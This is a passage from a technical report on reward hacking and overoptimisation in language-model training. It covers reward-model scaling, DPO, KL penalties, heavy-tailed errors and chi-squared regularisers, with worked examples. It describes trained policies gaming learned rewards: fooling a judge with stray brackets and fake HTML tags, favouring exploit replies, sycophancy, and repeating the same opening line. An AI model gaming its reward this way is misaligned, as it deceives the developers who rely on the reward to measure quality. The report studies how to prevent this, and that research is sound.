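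With newer language models, a larger reward model still helps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a language model as a judge to pick the better of two stories instead of a reward model that outputs a score. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold ratings. When judges gave their verdict without reasoning first, a policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 Elo points with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

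More comparisons also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but only past a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on test pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The gold reward after optimisation also improved with new comparisons but not with repetition. Past the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the team found no clean formula linking $a$ and $b$ to the number of comparisons.

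### The same hump without a reward model

A developer can skip the separate reward model altogether. The regularised objective from the start of this report has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in comparisons, so the developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons:

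$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{other})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{other})}\Big).$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no reinforcement learning, and the policy never generates replies for a reward model to score, so one might expect it to avoid overoptimisation.

True reward can also rise and then fall when a policy is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, which controls the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the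 models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the share of comparisons that the policy won rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but don't settle its exact form. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* later repeated the test with a gold reward model as judge and found that, with $\beta=0.01$, all but one of the earlier methods it compared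 still overoptimised.

DPO is known to lengthen replies, so length was an obvious possible cause of the hump. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training their 2.8-billion-parameter model. The curve changed, but the hump remained and may even have become worse. In weaker models, length explained more of the variation in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which serves as the learned reward.

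A more basic cause is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives equally often. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each reply wins one. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal probability, whatever the probability of C. A policy that gives A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% of the time and C the other 98%. In a small simulated task built to resemble text generation, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability from the compared sequences to sequences absent from the data.

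### Whether larger policies overoptimise sooner

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger, more capable policy found the reward model's errors faster. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold reward was also almost the same.

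Later results differ on whether larger policies overoptimise sooner. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. But a model trained with DPO is in effect its own reward model, so a larger policy there also means a larger reward model, which should reduce overoptimisation. Raychev and colleagues varied the policy's size independently of the judge. With a judge that reasoned before answering, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 of about 460 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's near step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end. With a judge that answered immediately, the largest policy kept improving almost to the end.

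These findings don't strictly conflict, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step. Still, the 2022 study compared only two policy sizes, which is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, and the newer result is a reason to doubt it.

### Other possible shapes

True reward often rises and then falls, but with best-of-n and similar methods it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list these four curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and state a theorem that no true reward can produce more than one turning point.

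The theorem is too strong as stated. A counterexample is a chatbot whose replies, ranked from lowest to highest learned reward, have a true reward of 0 in the bottom half, 1 from the 50th to the 99th percentile, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that.

| Replies drawn | Average true reward of the chosen reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

This curve changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned reward increases. That condition may hold for averages over many prompts, but it can fail on a single prompt. The results for the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water were much like those in the table.

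### How much gain the comparisons can support

The missing formula for data came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work with a deliberately simple model. Every possible reply has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each reply is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ measures how much the candidates for different prompts overlap. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of $K$ nats. Then no policy can beat the reference policy's average gold reward by more than

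$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from the KL budget comes first. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the gold reward of its reply is normally distributed around the average. A standard inequality then limits how far a policy within $K$ nats can raise that average. For every positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

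The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This gives a reason why Gao and colleagues' curves at first rise roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

The limit from the data comes from counting the compared replies. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so their expected reward is the average. Of the compared replies, at most $2pM$ on average are candidates for a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, or an uncompared reply if they are all below average. Bounding the expected maximum gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit.

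| Comparisons $M$ | Overlap $p$ | $\log(1+2pM)$, in nats | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 14.5 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

With full overlap, a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only about a fifth. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond 9.9 nats cannot raise it. The overlap $p$ and the number of comparisons $M$ matter only through their product $pM$, so a hundredfold loss of overlap has the same effect as discarding 99% of the comparisons.

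Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes fairly close to the ceiling. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies and compares every pair, which ranks them completely. With 10,000 comparisons, that is 141 replies, and the best of them is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. With a million comparisons, it is 1,414 replies, and the best is about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. For large $M$ and $K$, with $p$ fixed, the ceiling is at most about $\sqrt2$ times what this policy achieves, even when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise.

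To test the formula, the team used a gold reward with 70 billion parameters and learned rewards with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each learned reward on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of replies to up to 1,000 prompts. They then drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in this peak that each type of curve explains.

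| Reward model and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weak evidence for the exact formula.

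The formula's fit is also surprising. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about replies outside the dataset, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the learned rewards helped only by generalising to unseen replies. The theory might still apply if its "replies" are broad types of reply, but then the number of types and $p$ are unknown. The experiment also did not use human comparisons or train a policy. The bound describes a ceiling that levels off, and does not predict that the true reward will fall once the KL budget exceeds what the data support. That fall happens only if the learned reward is wrong about the replies it scores highest.

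### Trusting the gold reward and the KL divergence

All these curves use the gold reward as a stand-in for the true reward, which Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation. Where the gold reward differs from what people want, the true reward could peak earlier than these curves show.

Raychev and colleagues' experiments show how much a gold reward can miss. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot tell that hundreds of others begin the same way. The ratings also depended on the judge. The gold judge usually favoured policies trained with judges that answered at once over those trained with judges that reasoned first. When the team showed a different model 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the gold judge's favourites 42 times, barely more than chance.

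Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward, and overoptimised, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL budget that suits one method can be quite wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

KL divergence measures all change in the policy, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the reference policy opens one reply in a thousand with a particular greeting, and training makes the policy use it every time but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces, even though the answers are no better or worse. A harmful change can also add very little to the average KL divergence. If a policy starts giving dangerous advice on one prompt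 in a thousand, and its KL divergence on those prompts is 10 nats, the average rises by only 0.01 nats.

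## Penalising distance from the reference policy

Despite these weaknesses, developers use a KL divergence penalty as their standard protection against reward hacking. We can show what the penalty prevents and what it allows with a small example and the formula for the best policy under the penalty, which is also the basis of DPO.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of reply $y$. The objective is

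$$F(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

With its scaling factor $Z$ written out, the formula for the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the learned reward, as in the derivation of DPO, leaves a constant, which is $\beta\log Z$. Putting the result into the objective cancels the reference policy and gives

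$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a prompt. The third is an exploit, a terrible reply that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

| Reply | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
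|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | −5 | 5 |

The formula gives the best policy at each penalty weight.

| Weight $\beta$ | Plain | Helpful | Exploit | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.11% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
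| 1.25 | 79.8% | 19.7% | 0.48% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 3.06 | −2.68 | 4.77 |

The learned reward rises in every row. The true reward peaks at about 0.174, near $\beta=1.15$, and falls back to its starting level by about $\beta=0.83$. The collapse is sudden because halving $\beta$ squares the factor by which the formula multiplies each reply's probability. At $\beta=1$ the exploit's factor is 148, and at $\beta=0.5$ it is about 22,000.

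As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exploit's share approaches 100%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states more generally that the best policy without the KL term is degenerate, giving only the highest-scoring reply. A very large $\beta$ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. The useful values of $\beta$ lie in between, and a developer needs some information about the true reward to find them.

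Training software estimates the penalty from sampled replies, and one very unlikely reply can make the estimate jump. A common remedy is to clip the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at some limit. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that clipping makes the estimate less noisy but adds an error that more samples do not remove.

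That error can make exploits much more common. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty for always giving the exploit should be $0.5\times\log 10{,}000$, or 4.6 points, which is nearly as large as its learned reward of 5. If the software clips the logarithm at 5, the penalty is only 2.5 points, and the best policy gives the exploit more than 99% of the time instead of 57%.

### The penalty compared with early stopping

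Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the starting policy, all the runs followed the same curve. A heavier penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping it early would have done. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. The team warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm.

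This equivalence is exact in an idealised version of training. Suppose each training step multiplies every reply's probability by $e^{0.1\,\hat r(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one, with no penalty. After $k$ steps, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{0.1k\,\hat r(y)}$, which is the best policy under a penalty with $\beta=10/k$. The table's rows for weights of 2, 1.25, 1 and 0.5 therefore also show the policies reached by stopping unpenalised training after 5, 8, 10 and 20 steps.

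Real training follows this rule only loosely. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which already discourages each update from moving far from the most recent policy. This slowed the growth of the KL divergence from the starting policy and, for reasons the team did not know, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did.

Later comparisons have given conflicting results on whether the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, training an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdicts without reasoning first. As measured by a larger gold judge, reward hacking was much the same with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as with no penalty.

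This agrees with Gao and colleagues, but it may also mean that every weight tested was too small. In the three-reply example, the policy chooses the exploit almost every time at weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and someone who tried only those would conclude that the penalty does nothing. How large the weight must be depends on the scale of the reward.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to the KL penalty, but they also trained policies with a tuned KL penalty and with no regulariser. They found a clear benefit from the penalty. In one experiment, a language model supplied the preferences for training a reward model and also judged the trained policies' replies against reference replies. The penalty raised the share of comparisons the policy won from 12.8% to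 16.9% with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% with 3 billion.

These runs all used early stopping based on the win rate during training, so the penalty should have added little if it only stopped runs early. The team chose the best of several penalty weights for each model size, which favours the penalty somewhat, but probably not enough to explain gains this large.

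Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies on school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a set of rules that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a score for the policy's solution from a small language model that was given the correct answer. The table gives the share of test problems each policy solved.

| Policy size and reward | Before training | No regulariser | KL penalty |
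|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When rules supplied the reward, the penalty made the smaller policy worse and hardly affected the larger one. When the judge supplied it, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability without the penalty and improved considerably with it. In one of the hacked runs, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping training earlier might also have prevented much of the damage.

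### Where developers keep the penalty

Developers make roughly the same distinction. They typically keep the penalty when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty: to preserve what the reference policy already knows and to reduce reward hacking. The first reason would apply even if the learned reward were perfect.

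Many developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. A rule that compares a final answer with the correct one leaves less to exploit, and learning to reason at length may require large changes to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the 2025 language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. As of November 2026, developers had not settled whether to keep it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites methods that omit the penalty and other work in which a carefully designed one improved both reasoning and stability.

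A policy trained on a learned reward can also improve for a long time without the penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small chatbot without the penalty, using PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO. The gold reward peaked at 27 nats from the reference policy with PPO and at 39 nats with GRPO. A budget of 10 nats would have prevented part of this gain, but without a budget the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

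### When errors have heavy tails

The exploit in the three-reply example has a learned reward of only 5. Suppose instead that a reply has a learned reward of 10,000 and that the reference policy gives it once in a million times. Raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the average learned reward by about 10. The KL divergence is

$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx 0.006\text{ nats}.$$

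With $\beta=1$, the penalty for a gain of 10 points is 0.006. The chatbot is no more helpful, since 999 replies in 1,000 come from the same distribution as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when such bargains are available. The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

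$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

Suppose the probability that a reply from the reference policy has a learned reward above $x$ is $x^{-1.5}$. This distribution is heavy-tailed, and one reply in a million scores above 10,000. A policy can then gain the same 10 points of average learned reward from rarer, higher-scoring replies, and the rarer those replies are, the smaller the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

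| Learned reward above | Reference probability | Raised to | Gain in average learned reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | At least 10 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10 | 0.00008 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 million | At least 10 | 0.000001 |

To gain $c$ points of average reward from replies that score about $x$, a policy must raise their probability to $c/x$. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly $c/x$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rises. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $x$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows. If the distribution is normal with standard deviation 1, the logarithm grows like $x^2/2$, and the divergence rises to about $cx/2$ nats.

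Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average under such policies ends up no higher than under the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Training may not find these policies, because others with a larger KL divergence can also score very highly.

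The penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Write the learned reward as $V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. The best policy reweights replies by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the true reward has the same distribution under this policy as it would if the learned reward had no error. The error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under both conditions, the average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero, provided that the true reward has no upper limit.

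To find out which case applies in practice, the team scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with two public reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the chatbot's texts were close to normally distributed, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

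Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that would maximise the larger model's score. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average learned reward by only about 0.02. Best-of-n could draw about 1.7 million replies for the same KL divergence.

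This is reasonable evidence that these two reward models had no catastrophic exploits that a policy could reach while staying close to the reference policy. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the team measured the tails of the rewards rather than of the errors. A later reward model could also behave differently. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, though a cap distorts tasks in which huge gains and losses are real, such as trading shares.

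Light tails do not explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depended on the true reward. They also do in the three-reply example, where no learned reward exceeds 5, so there is no heavy tail, but the only error is in the learned reward for the worst reply.

Errors that depend on the true reward can do harm even if they average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Replies with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other replies have no error. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre reply with a large positive error than from an excellent reply. As the threshold for accepting a reply rises, the average true reward of accepted replies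 stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow indefinitely. Its limit should be 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre replies with a true reward near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

### Rare replies and small average errors

Fluri and colleagues extend their work on safe data distributions to regularised training. They prove one positive and one negative theorem, both stated in terms of the learned reward's average error on its training data.

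The positive theorem requires a continuous regulariser that is smallest at the reference policy and data that include every state-action pair. It also requires that training on the true reward with the same regulariser would change the reference policy. Under these conditions, a small enough average error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, and the required error can again be impractically small.

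In the negative theorem, the limit $\epsilon$ on the average error is fixed in advance. The theorem concerns a deterministic policy that is as bad as possible under the true reward. If the state-action pairs this policy visits make up at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$ of the data, some learned reward meets the error limit but leads to unacceptable regret despite the regulariser. $C$ is always finite and depends on the environment, the regulariser and its weight, among other things. To outweigh the penalty, the learned reward must overrate the bad behaviour by more than it would without the regulariser, so the behaviour must be rarer in the data to keep the average error within the limit.

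A further theorem covers the usual way of training chatbots, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a reward from comparisons between the reference policy's replies, then optimises that reward with a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad reply is sufficiently rare under the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues expect this to be common, because a language model gives very little total probability to the great majority of possible replies.

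The three-reply example shows how little the penalty helps against such a reward. With $\beta=1$, a learned reward of 14 for the exploit is enough to make the best policy choose the exploit 99% of the time. The error of that learned reward, averaged over the reference policy's replies, is only 0.03% of the range of true rewards. If the developer raises $\beta$ to 10, a learned reward of 140 has the same effect, and the average error is only 0.24% of the range.

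The rarer a reply is, the harder it is to notice that the learned reward overrates it. If the reference policy gives a reply with probability $q$, the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only like $\beta\log(1/q)$, while the reply's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to $q$. For an exploit with a probability of one in 100 million, a score of about 23 is enough at $\beta=1$, and the average error is about 0.000005% of the range. No realistic test on the reference policy's replies would detect an error that small. These are worst cases, though, as in training without a regulariser.

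### The cost of a biased reference policy

The penalty can also reduce the true reward when the learned reward is exactly right. If the reward model scored the exploit correctly at −5, the best policy at $\beta=1$ would give the plain reply 77% of the time and the helpful one 23%. This is because the reference policy gives the plain reply much more often, and the penalty keeps the new policy close to it.

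*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with almost the same numbers. In its example, a language model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With these values as the reward and $\beta=1$, the trained model still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time.

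A smaller $\beta$ would weaken the bias but also the protection against errors. In the three-reply example, even with a correct reward, $\beta$ must be lowered to about 0.23 for the best policy to give the helpful reply 90% of the time. At that weight, the flawed reward leads to the exploit almost every time. Because $\beta$ controls both effects, a developer who does not know where the reward is wrong cannot choose it well for both.

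Wang, Lin and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. They limit rewards to between 0 and a cap, and prove that the best reward for the user gives the cap to every reply the user values above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. For each prompt, the threshold is the average value to the user of the resulting policy's replies. In the political example, changing the rewards from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3 raises the share of neutral replies from 23% to 69%.

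The cap can also limit the damage from an exploit. In the three-reply example with the flawed rewards, the method with a cap of 3 gives the plain reply 0 and the other two 3 each. At $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the helpful reply 69% of the time and the exploit only 0.07% of the time. Its true reward is 0.69, about four times the best that any $\beta$ achieves with the original scores. This works because the exploit was rare to begin with and can no longer score higher than the helpful reply. The team's experiments steered replies as the model wrote them instead of retraining it. GPT-4 rated the method's replies at least as good as those of each competing method more than 66% of the time on average.

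### What the penalty limits and what it leaves unrepaired

A standard inequality shows what a small KL divergence guarantees. Let $h(y)$ be the size of the learned reward's error on reply $y$. Wang, Liu and Blanchet use the fact that, for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

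In the three-reply example, the error is 10 for the exploit and 0 for the other replies. At $\beta=1$, the best policy's average error is 0.13, and the inequality, with the best $\lambda$, limits it to 0.26. At $\beta=0.5$, the average error is 5.7 and the limit is 5.9. A developer can estimate the KL divergence but not the last term, which depends on the unknown true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, that term is infinite for every $\lambda$, so the inequality gives no limit.

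A KL penalty can limit how much a policy gains from reward errors that are rare under the reference policy, as long as the errors are not too extreme. Wang, Liu and Blanchet call the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still trains on the same flawed reward, though within a smaller region.

If the learned reward overrates replies that are already common under the reference policy, a larger $\beta$ makes the shift towards them smaller but does not reverse it. When two replies are equally likely under the reference policy, the best policy favours the one with the higher learned reward at every $\beta$. If the reference policy gave the plain reply 80% of the time and the helpful reply and the exploit 10% each, the true reward would fall below its starting level at every penalty weight. Sycophancy can be an error of this kind, since a chatbot may often agree with a user's mistake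 before any reinforcement learning.

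## Regularisers that keep the policy where the reward is accurate

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the reference policy even where the learned reward is accurate. A better regulariser would restrict the policy only where the learned reward is inaccurate, but a developer who does not know the true reward has to guess where that is. One method bases this guess on how often the reference policy visits a situation, another on whether similar text appears in the reward model's training data, and a third on how abruptly the learned reward changes.

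### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation $\rho$ between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, which also appears in their definition of reward hacking. They prove that if $\rho$ is positive, then for any policy $\pi$ that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat r)}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\right).$$

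The left-hand side is the improvement in true return over the reference policy. Its unit is $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in learned return, in the learned reward's own standard deviations, and the developer can measure it. The square root is a deduction for how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved. The distance it uses is the chi-squared divergence,

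$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}.$$

The deduction is the largest gain in learned return that the policy could have made from errors alone. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the learned one leaves the part that the true reward does not predict. Under the reference policy, this part has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much its average can rise when the occupancy measure moves by a given chi-squared divergence.

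A weaker correlation does not improve the bound, despite the factor $1/\rho$. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$. That multiplier is 0.63 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.05 when it is 0.1.

Removing the constants from the bound leaves an objective for training:

$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi,\hat r)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

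In the earlier example with a plain reply, a helpful reply and an exploit, the correlation is 0.946 and $\lambda$ is 0.099. The table compares the best policy under this objective with the best policy that any KL penalty can produce.

| Policy | Plain | Helpful | Exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| KL penalty at its best weight | 78.5% | 20.8% | 0.67% | 0.17 |
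| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=0.099$ | 0.0% | 98.6% | 1.43% | 0.91 |

The bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.67, and the actual improvement is 0.81. The chi-squared penalty does much better than the KL penalty because it reweights replies differently. Under a KL penalty, a reply's probability grows exponentially with its learned reward, so any weight that makes the helpful reply common makes the exploit far more common. Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability grows only linearly once it is above a cutoff. The helpful reply becomes about 10 times as likely as before and the exploit 143 times as likely, but the exploit is still rare.

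This result depends on knowing the correlation quite precisely. A developer who believed it was 0.992 instead of 0.946 would set $\lambda$ to 0.038, and the best policy would then give the exploit every time. Rare errors make the correlation hard to estimate. Even with access to the true reward, a developer who sampled 1,000 replies from the reference policy would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. In a sample without exploits, the correlation would be perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

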